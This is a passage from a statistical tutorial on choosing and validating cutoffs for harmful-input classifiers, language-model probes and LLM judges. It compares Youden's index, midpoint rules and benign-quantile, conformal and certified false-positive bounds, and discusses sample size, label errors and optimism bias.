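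The default cutoff can also coincide with the midpoint. Logistic regression, a common way of training a linear probe, fits weights so that the sigmoid of the weighted sum predicts the label. Its 0.5 boundary is the midpoint if both groups are normal with the same spread and equally common in the training data, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*. In a simulation with 100 examples per group, the cutoff lines from logistic regression and three other linear methods nearly coincided.

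Unequal groups in the training data move the default. Suppose a probe learns accurate probabilities from data with nine benign inputs for every harmful one. In the two-normal model, a probability of 0.5 then corresponds to a score of 1.5 + (ln 9)/3, or 2.23, where recall is 78% and FPR is 1.3%. The Youden cutoff is still 1.5, which now corresponds to a probability of 0.1. This holds generally. By Bayes' theorem, if π is the share of harmful inputs in the data, the probability of harm at a given score is

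p = π × f₁ / [π × f₁ + (1 − π) × f₀].

Where the densities are equal, p = π. If the probabilities are accurate, the Youden cutoff is therefore π, the share of harmful inputs, and it equals 0.5 only when half the inputs are harmful.

### Unequal spread

If both groups are normal but one is more spread out, the curves cross away from the midpoint. Thiele and Hirschfeld give the Youden cutoff for this case. With μ₀ and s₀ for the mean and standard deviation of benign scores, and μ₁ and s₁ for those of harmful scores, it is

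c* = [(μ₁s₀² − μ₀s₁²) − s₀s₁ × √D] / (s₀² − s₁²),

where D = (μ₁ − μ₀)² + (s₀² − s₁²) × ln(s₀²/s₁²).

In a simulated example by Zhang, positives make up 20% of cases. The positive group has mean 1.48 and variance 0.43, and the negative group is more spread out, with mean −1.56 and variance 4.11. If the positives are treated as harmful inputs, the formulas give the following results. The last row shows the cutoff with the fewest errors overall.

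| Rule | Cutoff | FPR | Recall | J | Share of all inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of means | −0.04 | 22.7% | 99.0% | 0.76 | 18.3% |
| Youden | 0.32 | 17.7% | 96.1% | 0.78 | 14.9% |
| Fewest errors | 0.86 | 11.6% | 82.8% | 0.71 | 12.7% |

The midpoint is too low because it doesn't account for how widely the benign scores are spread. Youden's rule raises the cutoff towards the tightly clustered harmful scores, which lowers recall by 3 percentage points and FPR by 5. A detector for one narrow kind of harm might produce this pattern, since its harmful examples resemble each other while ordinary traffic is varied.

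An unequal spread doesn't always matter much. In the running example with means of 0 and 3, doubling the standard deviation of the harmful scores moves the Youden cutoff only from 1.5 to 1.42. J is 0.707 at both cutoffs because it is nearly flat around its maximum, so a slightly misplaced cutoff lowers it very little. Such a small shift can still noticeably change the share of benign inputs flagged, which is 6.7% at 1.5 and 7.8% at 1.42.

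### Skew, long tails and the choice of scale

A skewed distribution has a longer tail on one side, which pulls the mean towards it. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* simulates lognormal scores, meaning scores whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. The logarithms have a mean of 2.5 in one group and 3.78 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. Because the standard deviations are equal, the Youden cutoff on the logarithmic scale is the midpoint of the two means, 3.14. This corresponds to a score of about 23.1 on the original scale, which is quite different from the midpoints on that scale.

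| Rule on the original scale | Cutoff | FPR | Recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden | 23.1 | 10.0% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Midpoint of medians | 28.0 | 4.8% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Midpoint of means | 31.7 | 2.8% | 74% | 0.71 |

The harmful group's long upper tail raises its mean to 49.7, although half of its scores are below 44. This also raises the midpoint of the means, which then misses 26% of harmful inputs instead of 10%. Using medians instead of means reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Thiele and Hirschfeld found in simulations with lognormal and gamma distributions that the closed-form Youden cutoff, which assumes normally distributed scores, also fails on such data. The exhaustive search doesn't assume any particular distribution.

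Maximizing Youden's index depends only on the order of the scores, so taking logarithms, or applying any other transformation that preserves order, doesn't change how it splits the labelled inputs. A midpoint rule depends on the distances between scores, so the same transformation can change its split.

The midpoint of means depends on whether operators of harmful-input classifiers average logits or probabilities. For the twenty scores, the midpoint of the mean logits is −0.154, which corresponds to a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.4825. Both split the examples the same way. If the classifier had given its highest-scoring harmful input a probability of 0.999999 instead of 0.98, the midpoint of mean probabilities would rise by just 0.001, but the midpoint of mean logits would rise to the equivalent of 0.585. The benign input at 0.58 would then no longer be flagged. This improves the result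 here, but only by luck, because the shift comes from a different input that any reasonable cutoff would catch. The midpoint of medians wouldn't move on either scale.

A long tail of benign scores is a more practical problem, because it can extend past the midpoint of the means without moving it much. In the example, the midpoint falls between the two highest benign scores, 0.41 and 0.58. If the highest score were 0.61 instead of 0.58, the midpoint would rise by only 0.0015, but Youden's rule would require a cutoff above 0.61.

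An independent developer built a probe on Falcon3-1B-Instruct, an open language model with about one billion parameters, and found that some harmless prompts formed a long, noisy tail of scores. The midpoint between the harmful and harmless means would have fallen inside this tail and caused avoidable false positives. The developer instead searched the training scores exhaustively for the cutoff with the highest accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly, and got 0.8989. Maximising accuracy selects the same cutoffs as maximising J when harmful and harmless prompts are equal in number, as in the developer's training set of 250 each, because accuracy then equals (J + 1)/2. If harmless prompts had outnumbered harmful ones, maximising accuracy could have given a higher cutoff. The developer also chose the cutoff on the same prompts used to build the probe, and their scores may separate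 more cleanly than those of new prompts.

### The costs that J implies

J equals 1 − (miss rate + FPR), so maximising it minimises the sum of the two error rates. A one-point rise in FPR lowers J as much as a one-point fall in recall. Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, quotes this sentence and shows that it is true for individual cases only when half the population is diseased.

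The cost formula from the previous section leads to the same result. The cheapest cutoff is where f₁/f₀ equals (1 − π) × C_F / (π × C_M), and the Youden cutoff is where f₁/f₀ equals 1. The two coincide only if

C_M / C_F = (1 − π) / π.

At a base rate of 10%, an operator who uses Youden's cutoff treats a miss as 9 times as bad as a false flag. At 1% the factor is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999.

Such a weighting can produce more errors than flagging nobody. In one of Thiele and Hirschfeld's examples, 532 people completed a questionnaire, 36 of whom had previously attempted suicide. The Youden cutoff identified 32 of the 36 but also flagged 68 of the other 496 people. That makes 72 errors, compared with 36 if the questionnaire had flagged nobody. The cutoff makes sense only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and using J in this sample amounts to counting a miss as about 14 times as bad.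 That may well be right for a questionnaire that leads to a conversation with a clinician, but the figure comes only from the ratio of people without a previous attempt to people with one in the sample.

The implied factor also changes with the base rate. Smits compares two groups of 120 people who take the same test. The disease affects a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other, but recall and FPR are the same in both groups at each of three cutoffs. J selects the middle cutoff for both. A measure that treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad selects the highest cutoff for the mostly healthy group and the middle one for the mostly diseased group. There seems to be little reason for a doctor to mind a missed case less because the disease is more common, or for an operator to mind a missed harmful input less because the service attracts more abuse.

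Some uses fit J's assumption. Smits accepts it for screening a population for a rare disease, when a positive result only sends the person to a doctor. A first-stage probe that escalates requests to a better classifier is similar, provided the operator can handle the number of escalations. Smits objects to using J by default, and adds that a test still in early development doesn't need a cutoff, since AUC can measure its usefulness.

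An operator who prefers other costs can keep the same algorithm and weight the two rates. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes such a generalised index, which amounts to maximising

recall(c) − R × FPR(c), with R = (1 − π) × C_F / (π × C_M).

Plain J is the weighted index with R = 1. If a miss is as bad as 100 false flags and the base rate is 0.1%, R is about 10, which raises the cutoff in the two-normal model from 1.5 to 2.27. In the twenty-score example, the cutoff would stay in the same gap even with an R of 1,000, because no benign example scores above 0.58 and the FPR is therefore already zero at 0.62. With so few benign scores, the weighted index can't distinguish an FPR of 5% from one of 0.01%.

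### J for evaluating language-model judges

The strongest recent case for Youden's index concerns measurement. Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to label the responses of others, for instance to count how often each violates a safety policy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right measure for choosing such a judge. If a model violates the policy in a share x of its responses, the judge reports a share of

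y = recall × x + FPR × (1 − x).

When two models differ by Δx, the judge therefore reports a difference of

Δy = (recall − FPR) × Δx = J × Δx.

Suppose two models violate the policy in 10% and 20% of responses. A judge with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 18% and 26%. The judge's J is 0.8, so the real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. Collot and colleagues recommend setting a judge's cutoff where J is largest. They also recommend reporting balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks judges in the same order as J. They advise using separate labelled data for the cutoff and for the final evaluation.

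In 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best. The figure was 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1, which combines precision and recall. The judges' error rates were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%, so many were much worse than any judge a developer would consider. The models' violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%.

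The argument is convincing about the size of the measured difference. However, a judge's false positives also add random noise, which matters more when violations are rare. One of the paper's examples compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and falsely flags 133 other responses, for a J of 0.61. Judge B catches 47 and falsely flags 69, for a J of 0.49. With equal numbers of responses from each model, the clarity of a comparison is roughly proportional to J/√[y × (1 − y)], where y is the share of responses the judge flags. At a violation rate of 8.3%, the two judges are almost equal, at 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B. At 0.1%, the values are 1.74 for A and 1.86 for B, so B would detect a small difference between models more reliably despite its lower J.

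A developer who wants to estimate one model's violation rate, rather than compare it with another's, might also choose a different cutoff. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* recommends a prevalence-matched cutoff for this kind of estimate. This cutoff flags as many cases as are truly positive, so misses and false positives cancel out in the total. Ten of the twenty scored inputs are positive, and a cutoff of 0.58 flags ten, with one miss and one false positive.

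When a judge is used to measure a rate, its errors enter an average, which a developer can correct if the error rates are known. When it is used to block requests, each false flag affects a user and each miss lets a harmful request through, and real traffic contains far more benign requests than harmful ones. If judges A and B kept the same error rates as request filters at a base rate of 0.1%, A would catch about 193 more harmful requests per million than B but raise some 70,000 more false flags, or about 360 for each additional harmful request caught. On the paper's own labelled set, where violations are much more common, the ratio is only four to one. Collot and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, noting that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or a higher FPR, and that safety teams may put very high recall first.

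## How far a small labelled set can be trusted

An operator with a few dozen labelled examples has only a sample of each score distribution. Another sample of the same size would give a different cutoff and different measured error rates. The cutoff varies much more from sample to sample under Youden's rule than under the midpoint of means. Measuring a low false positive rate takes far more examples than placing a reasonable cutoff.

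### The effect of one changed score

If the highest benign score in the twenty-score example were 0.75 instead of 0.58, J would reach its maximum of 0.8 at two very different cutoffs. At 0.62 the classifier would catch nine of ten harmful inputs and flag one benign input, and at 0.35 it would catch all ten and flag two. The midpoint of means would move only from 0.4825 to 0.491.

Removing one more example breaks the tie, but the resulting threshold depends on which example is removed. Removing the benign input at 0.41 makes Youden's rule select 0.35, while removing the harmful input at 0.35 makes it select 0.62. The midpoint of means would be 0.479 in the first case and 0.516 in the second.

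The difference arises because the midpoint rule averages each class's scores, while Youden's rule uses only their order. With ten examples per class, raising one benign score by 0.17 raises the benign mean by 0.017 and the midpoint by 0.0085. Under Youden's rule, one example crossing a cutoff changes J there by 0.1, which is enough to make a distant cutoff look as good as the one chosen before.

### How quickly each cutoff settles

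In the two-normal model, the means are 3 apart and both standard deviations are 1. With n examples per class, each sample mean has a variance of 1/n. The midpoint is half the sum of the two sample means, so its variance is 1/(2n) and its standard error is 1/√(2n). Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

The Youden cutoff settles more slowly because J is nearly flat around its maximum. Compare the best cutoff with one a small distance δ away:

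1. The true J at the second cutoff is lower by about 0.19 × δ².
2. Only examples that score between the two cutoffs can reveal this difference, because all others fall on the same side of both. Each class has about 0.13 × δ of its examples there.
3. The random error in the measured difference is therefore about √(0.26 × δ/n).
4. The data can tell the cutoffs apart only when the true difference exceeds the random error. The two are equal when δ³ is proportional to 1/n.

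The typical error of the cutoff is proportional to 1/∛n, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples. Large-sample theory gives a standard error of about 0.98/∛n in this model. This approximation is rough for 20 examples per class, where only a few scores lie near the cutoff.

| Examples per class | Midpoint of means | Youden cutoff from fitted normal curves | Youden cutoff by exhaustive search |
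|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

An exhaustive search would need about 235 examples per class to be as precise as the midpoint is with 20, and about 930 to be as precise as the midpoint is with 50.

With 20 examples per class, sampling error lowers the true J by an average of only about 0.005 for the midpoint rule and 0.025 for the exhaustive search. The effect on benign users is larger. The best cutoff flags 6.7% of benign inputs. A cutoff one standard error too low flags about 9% under the midpoint rule and 13% under the exhaustive search.

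Sampling error was also large in simulations with skewed scores. *Comparison of methods of optimal cut-point selection for biomarkers in diagnostic medicine* reports that, for exponentially distributed scores with little overlap between the groups and a sample size of 50, the Youden cutoff had a mean squared error of 1.40. That is a typical error of about 1.2 on a true value of about 2.4. Bias accounts for less than a tenth of the squared error, and sampling variation for the rest. A rule that selects the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect classification had a mean squared error of 0.22. But the two rules aim at different cutoffs, so the lower error doesn't make the second rule a better way to estimate the Youden cutoff.

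### When the midpoint is the better bet

The midpoint's advantage depends on the shapes of the two distributions. If the shapes differ, the midpoint converges quickly to a cutoff that may be wrong, and more data won't correct it.

For the lognormal scores in the previous section, the midpoint of means loses about 0.09 of J however many examples the operator collects. The exhaustive search is already better with 20 examples per class, losing about 0.03 on average. But taking logarithms first reduces the midpoint's average loss to below 0.01, so for these scores it helps more than switching to the exhaustive search.

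Unequal spread alone may matter much less. When the standard deviation of the harmful scores is 2 instead of 1, the midpoint is 0.08 above the true Youden cutoff. The exhaustive search has a larger sampling error than this until there are roughly 4,000 examples per class, so with fewer examples the midpoint is on average closer to the true cutoff than the search result is.

With a few dozen examples per class, the midpoint is probably the better choice if both groups' scores look roughly symmetrical and similarly spread out. A probe's scores are more likely to meet this condition as logits than as probabilities. An exhaustive search is better for strongly skewed scores that no simple transformation corrects, and becomes more attractive with several hundred examples. A plot of forty scores can show a large difference in shape but not a subtle one, so some risk of bias remains.

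### Smoothed and fitted Youden cutoffs

An operator can keep Youden's target and estimate it with less noise by using kernel smoothing. This method replaces each score with a small bump and adds up the bumps in each class to get a smooth density curve. The operator then places the cutoff where the two curves cross, so a nearby gap or a single unusual score has less influence. Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, proposed one estimator from the raw counts and another from smoothed densities, and compared how quickly they converge. With the usual choice of bump width, the error of the smoothed cutoff is proportional to 1/n^0.4, which is between the rates for the exhaustive search and the midpoint. The operator has to choose the width, because wide bumps reduce noise but can shift the crossing point.

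A parametric estimate also assumes a particular shape for the score distributions. The operator calculates a mean and standard deviation for each class and puts them into the closed-form Youden cutoff for normal curves. With 20 examples per class, estimating the two standard deviations as well as the means raises the standard error only from 0.16 to 0.18 (see table). If the scores are close to normal and the spreads differ, correcting the midpoint is worth this small increase in error.

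*Estimation of the Youden Index and its associated cutoff point* (2005) compared these approaches and found that the empirical method, the most common one, performed worst overall. Kernel smoothing was generally best for estimating J, unless a transformation could make the data close to normal. Results for the cutoff varied more. The comparison supports moving away from raw counts in small samples, but it doesn't identify one replacement that suits every detector.

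A semiparametric method makes a weaker assumption. It models only the ratio of the harmful density to the benign density and leaves the shape of the benign scores open. In its simplest form,

ln[f₁(c) / f₀(c)] = α + β × c,

so the Youden cutoff, where the ratio is 1, is −α/β. The two-normal model with equal spreads satisfies this equation, and so do many pairs of skewed distributions. Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for Canadian Journal of Statistics paper on semiparametric inference* describes a version that also gives confidence intervals for J and the cutoff. If the ratio rises and then falls as scores increase, a straight line will misrepresent it, and the model needs an extra term.

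### Error rates that look too good

Youden's rule chooses the cutoff with the best results on the labelled examples. Those results are partly luck, because the rule favors cutoffs that happen to suit this sample. Error rates that an operator measures on the same examples therefore tend to be too low, which statisticians call optimism bias.

Simulations of diagnostic tests show roughly how large this bias can be. When true recall and true specificity (1 − FPR) were both 84%, samples of 40 gave estimates of about 90% for each, and samples of 200 gave about 86%. The samples of 40 therefore put J at about 0.80, when its true value was 0.68. The shape of the score distributions made little difference at a given sample size. More robust ways of choosing the cutoff reduced the bias, but they performed worse when their assumptions were wrong.

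The real gap is larger than 0.12, because a cutoff chosen from 40 examples is usually not the best one. Two normal distributions with means 2 standard deviations apart give the same true rates of 84%. In this model, a Youden cutoff chosen from 20 examples per class has a true J of about 0.65 on average, while the operator would expect 0.80. Measured results for the midpoint cutoff are much less optimistic, since no single example moves it much. Its measured recall averages 84.4% and its true recall 83.8%.

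A held-out set removes this bias. The operator chooses the cutoff on one group of examples, fixes it, and measures the error rates on another. The second group stays independent only as long as the operator doesn't adjust the cutoff after seeing the results. But an even split of 20 harmful examples leaves ten for choosing the cutoff and ten for measuring the error rates, so both steps become less precise.

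Cross-fitting uses every labelled example both to choose a cutoff and to test one. The operator divides the examples into, say, five parts, chooses a cutoff on four of them and tests it on the fifth. The operator repeats this for each part, adds up the errors, and then chooses the final cutoff on all the data. The resulting error rates describe the selection procedure on slightly smaller samples, not the final cutoff itself. If the five cutoffs differ widely, the final one is also unstable.

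The original twenty scores show how much this can matter. Leaving out one example at a time and placing the Youden cutoff in the middle of its gap gives two misses and one false flag:

| Example left out | Cutoff from the other 19 | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 0.35 | 0.60 | Missed |
| Harmful, 0.62 | 0.645 | Missed |
| Benign, 0.58 | 0.515 | Falsely flagged |
| Each of the other 17 | 0.60 | Correct |

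Youden's J falls from 0.9 on the full set to 0.7 in the leave-one-out test. The midpoint-of-means threshold has a J of 0.8 in both, so its apparent disadvantage of 0.1 becomes an advantage of 0.1.

The operator can use the bootstrap to estimate the optimism and subtract it. The operator draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled examples, with replacement and separately for each class, and chooses a cutoff on it. That cutoff's J on the new sample minus its J on the original data gives one estimate of the optimism. The correction is the average over several hundred repetitions. But standard bootstrap intervals for the location of an exhaustive-search Youden cutoff can have the wrong coverage even in large samples, because the cutoff depends heavily on a few nearby scores. Smoothing the scores before resampling reduces this problem.

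All these methods must repeat every choice that used the labels. If the operator also used the labelled examples to select a probe's layer or to decide between two rules, the cross-fitting or bootstrap loop has to make that choice again in each round.

### How many benign examples a low FPR needs

Even with a fixed cutoff and a clean test set, a small sample can't confirm a low FPR. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no false flags in n independent benign examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

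upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 50 benign examples is falsely flagged, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate (FPR) is 5.8%, so a service with a million benign requests a day could still wrongly flag 58,000 of them. The formula 3/n approximates this limit and gives 6% here. For the ten benign examples in the original twenty-score set, the limit at a cutoff of 0.60 is 26%, and even that is too low because the same examples helped choose the cutoff.

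The same reasoning gives the sample size needed to rule out a particular rate. With more false flags, the calculation again uses the binomial distribution to find the rate at which the observed number or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

| False flags observed | Benign examples needed to rule out an FPR of 1% | Benign examples needed to rule out an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
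| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |

These are the minimum sizes that can give a favorable result, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. If the true FPR is 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, the chance of no false flags in 299 examples is only 22%. An operator who wants a reasonable chance of passing should use a larger set and allow some false flags. The size should be fixed in advance, because adding examples until the result looks acceptable invalidates the 95% figure.

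Recall estimates from a small set are also uncertain. A detector that catches 18 of 20 harmful examples has an estimated recall of 90%, but the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. If it catches all 20, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 86%. Twenty examples are enough to reject a very poor detector, but not to choose between two cutoffs whose true recall is 85% and 90%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They require test examples drawn from the same population as the traffic and a cutoff chosen without using those examples. If the cutoff is chosen from the benign scores themselves, order statistics can give a related guarantee.

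### Similar AUCs with 100 examples per class

A larger labelled set can still leave the operating point uncertain. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained linear probes on 12 language models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts for each model. The study used another 50 prompts per class to select the layer, then evaluated the probes on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts, including 250 benign ones that superficially resemble harmful requests.

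The study compared several ways of turning the training activations into a score. The simplest uses the difference between the average harmful and average benign activations as the probe's direction. A second starts from that direction and adjusts it to rank as many harmful examples as possible above benign ones. Another scores each prompt by the angle between its activations and a learned direction.

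| Method | Mean AUC | Mean recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |

The top two methods differ by 0.007 in AUC and by 9 percentage points in recall. An operator who looked only at AUC might choose the simpler method and miss nearly 50% more harmful prompts. For one Qwen2.5 model, the adjustment raised AUC from 0.975 to 0.988 and recall from 65% to 83%. It did so by reducing the overlap between the upper tail of the benign scores and the harmful scores at the 1% cutoff.

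Guard models showed the same pattern. The nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.939 but a recall of 30% at 1% FPR. WildGuard reached 99.6% and Llama Guard 3 reached 93%, both higher than the average probe. ShieldGemma's result also depended strongly on which benign prompts set the cutoff. Its recall was between 80% and 95% against ordinary instructions, depending on the source of the harmful prompts, but between 15% and 31% against the benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

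The differences in recall are uncertain. For a Qwen2.5 model modified to stop refusing requests, the adjusted probe had an AUC of 0.981, with a 95% interval from 0.975 to 0.986. Its recall at 1% FPR was 72%, with an interval from 46% to 84%. The recall interval is wide because 1% of the 750 benign prompts is 7.5, so the cutoff depends on the seventh and eighth highest benign scores. When resampling changes those scores, the cutoff moves, and recall changes substantially because many harmful prompts score near it. Both intervals come from resampling the evaluation prompts, so they don't include variation from choosing a different 100 training examples per class.

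Llorente-Saguer used the evaluation data to set the cutoff for a 1% FPR. This is a fair way to compare probes, but an operator can't do it in deployment. If a cutoff fixed in advance flagged 7 of the 750 benign prompts, the 95% interval for its FPR would be about 0.4% to 1.9%. An operator with only the 100 benign training prompts couldn't rule out an FPR of 2.9%, even if the cutoff flagged none of them. The results are good evidence that 100 examples per class are enough to train a useful probe, but not that they are enough to set its cutoff at 1% FPR.

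With more training data, the difference of means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, whereas the adjusted probe kept improving up to 100. An operator with extra labelled examples must choose between using them for training and using them for measurement. Extra harmful examples are more useful for training if the larger problem is a weak probe, and for measurement if it is an unknown recall.

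### Duplicates, templates and shared quirks

The sample-size formulas assume independent examples, and many labelled sets have far fewer independent examples than rows. A developer might write 30 benign prompts and ask a language model for ten versions of each. The ten versions of a question about household bleach tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

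A standard correction from survey sampling estimates the effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth about 55 independent ones. With no false flags, the upper limit on FPR is then about 5.3% instead of 1%. If all versions of a prompt always get the same result, the effective size is 30 and the limit is 9.5%. The formula is only approximate for rare events, but counting groups instead of rows gives a safe lower bound on the effective size.

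Related examples can also make a held-out set less reliable. If five versions of a prompt help choose the cutoff and another five test it, the test partly measures performance on a prompt already used to choose the cutoff. The operator should keep each group of related examples on one side of the split and resample whole groups in the bootstrap.

A labelled set can contain far fewer independent examples than texts. For *CrisisFake*, a dataset for detecting AI-written disaster posts, Zhou and Zhan (2026) built 12,000 texts from 3,000 original posts about nine disasters, with four versions of each post. The dataset has at most 3,000 independent units for estimating how a detector performs on new posts about those disasters, and closer to nine for estimating how it performs in a new disaster. Zhou and Zhan calibrated thresholds on a separate collection covering 42 disaster events, because place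 names, hashtags and reporting styles differ between events, and a model that memorises them can score well on a random split. The same approach is needed for families of jailbreaks, or for separate applications that send requests to the same model.

A quirk that all examples of a class share is harder to correct. Every harmful prompt that Llorente-Saguer took from the AdvBench collection ended in a full stop, while almost none of the benign prompts from Alpaca did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation from all prompts before training. Without this step, a classifier that relied on punctuation would also have scored well on a held-out set from the same two collections, and a narrow confidence interval would have made that result more convincing. More examples from the same source would have the same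 quirk, but testing on data from other sources can expose it.

### Label errors near the cutoff

The formulas also assume correct labels. Mistakes are likely to be most common near the cutoff, because ambiguous requests are hard for both the reviewer and the classifier. Labels near the cutoff also affect the Youden cutoff most. If a reviewer had labelled the harmful input at 0.62 as benign, the Youden cutoff in the original example would rise from 0.60 to 0.665. The same mistake on the harmful input at 0.98 would not change the cutoff, since every plausible cutoff would flag that input. The midpoint of means would rise by about 0.03 in either case.

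For a low FPR, even a few label errors can matter more than sampling error. If a share ε of the examples labelled benign is really harmful, the expected measured rate is

measured FPR = (1 − ε) × FPR + ε × recall.

Suppose the true FPR is 0.1%, recall is 75%, and one in 200 examples labelled benign is actually harmful. The measured FPR is then 0.47%, almost five times the true rate, and most of the apparent false flags are correct detections. Adding examples with the same share of label errors would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate. An operator who raised the cutoff to bring the measured FPR down to 0.1% would lose recall unnecessarily.

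Reviewing the labels of all false flags is therefore worthwhile, but it biases the measured error rates downward. A reviewer who checks only the apparent errors can remove some of them but can't find new ones, such as a harmful input that the classifier and the original reviewer both considered benign. A fairer check also covers a random sample of the inputs the classifier seemed to get right, and hides both the score and the original label from the second reviewer.

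## Setting the cutoff from benign traffic

An operator with many benign inputs and few harmful ones can set the cutoff from the benign inputs alone. This benign-quantile rule keeps the false positive rate (FPR) near a chosen limit as long as future benign traffic resembles the calibration set. All the harmful examples can then be used to measure recall, though the rule doesn't ensure high recall.

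### The benign-quantile rule

The rule has four steps:

1. Score a large set of benign inputs that played no part in training.
2. Choose the highest acceptable FPR, α.
3. Place the cutoff as low as possible while flagging at most a share α of these inputs.
4. Apply the cutoff to the labelled harmful examples and count how many it catches.

To flag at most 1% of 1,000 benign inputs, the operator sets the cutoff just above the eleventh-highest score, so that it flags ten. In the two-normal model, this cutoff is near 2.33, where recall is 75%. Suppose the operator also has 40 harmful examples and the cutoff catches 30. This 75% estimate of recall isn't biased upward, because the operator didn't use the harmful examples to set the cutoff, but its 95% interval still runs from 59% to 87%.

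Like Youden's rule, the quantile rule depends only on the order of the scores, so it works equally well on logits and probabilities. But it doesn't use the scores of harmful inputs, so it flags 1% of benign inputs even when a higher cutoff would catch just as many harmful ones, as can happen when the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly.

### Why the plain rule often exceeds its limit

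A threshold that flags 1% of a calibration sample can flag more than 1% of all benign traffic. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that a classifier that meets a false positive rate (FPR) limit on its sample is still likely to have a true FPR much larger than that limit. Neyman–Pearson classification minimizes misses while keeping the true FPR within a set limit. Tong and colleagues developed a procedure for this that works with any score-producing classifier.

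The chance of exceeding the limit follows from the ranks of the scores. Let T_r be the r-th highest of n benign calibration scores, and place the cutoff just above it, so that it flags r − 1 calibration inputs. The true FPR exceeds α only if fewer than r calibration inputs come from the highest-scoring share α of all benign traffic. Each input has a chance α of coming from that share, so

P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(n, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, r − 1.

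With the plain rule's cutoff above the eleventh-highest of 1,000 scores, there is a 58% chance that the true FPR exceeds the 1% limit, although usually by little. In nine samples out of ten, the true FPR would be between 0.6% and 1.7%.

The certified version of the rule uses the largest r for which this probability is at most a chosen δ, such as 5%. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 1% limit, r is 5, so the cutoff flags four of them instead of ten.

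The smallest usable calibration set is one where r = 1 just qualifies, meaning that the cutoff lies above every benign score. The sum then reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 benign inputs. With 58, even a cutoff above all of them would leave a 5.1% chance that the true FPR exceeds 5%. The minimum is 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. These minimums are the same as for a test with no false flags.

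If the calibration set is smaller than this, no cutoff can be certified. Gao applied the certified rule to activation monitors for AI agents, and one benchmark had only 23 independent benign cases. A 10% limit needs 29, so the monitor abstained, and Gao didn't count its zero false alarms as a success. The earlier twenty-score example also has too few benign scores. A cutoff above all ten of them would have a 60% chance of a true FPR above 5%.

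Certification makes the cutoff stricter, and a small calibration set makes this more costly. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the two-normal model gives these results:

| Benign calibration inputs | Number the cutoff flags | Average true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |
| 100,000 | about 950 | 0.95% | 74% |

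A cutoff at exactly 1% would have a recall of 75%. Collecting 10,000 benign inputs instead of 299 recovers most of the lost recall without labeling any more harmful inputs.

### Conformal cutoffs and Clopper–Pearson bounds

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for adding error guarantees to a model's outputs, leads to a similar cutoff. It gives each new input a p-value,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1),

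and flags the input if p is at most α. This is the same as placing the cutoff just above T_r, with r equal to α × (n + 1) rounded down. A new benign input from the same population is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of a false flag is at most α.

That chance is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For a 5% limit, the conformal rule needs only 19 benign inputs, but the resulting cutoff has a 38% chance of a true FPR above 5%. With 59 inputs, the conformal cutoff flags two of them and the chance is 43%, whereas the certified cutoff flags none and the chance is 5%. The three versions differ as follows for 1,000 benign inputs and a 1% limit:

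| Rule | Calibration inputs flagged | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% | Recall at the average FPR, two-normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% | 76% |
| Conformal | 9 | 1.00% | 46% | 75% |
| Certified, 95% | 4 | 0.50% | 3% | 66% |

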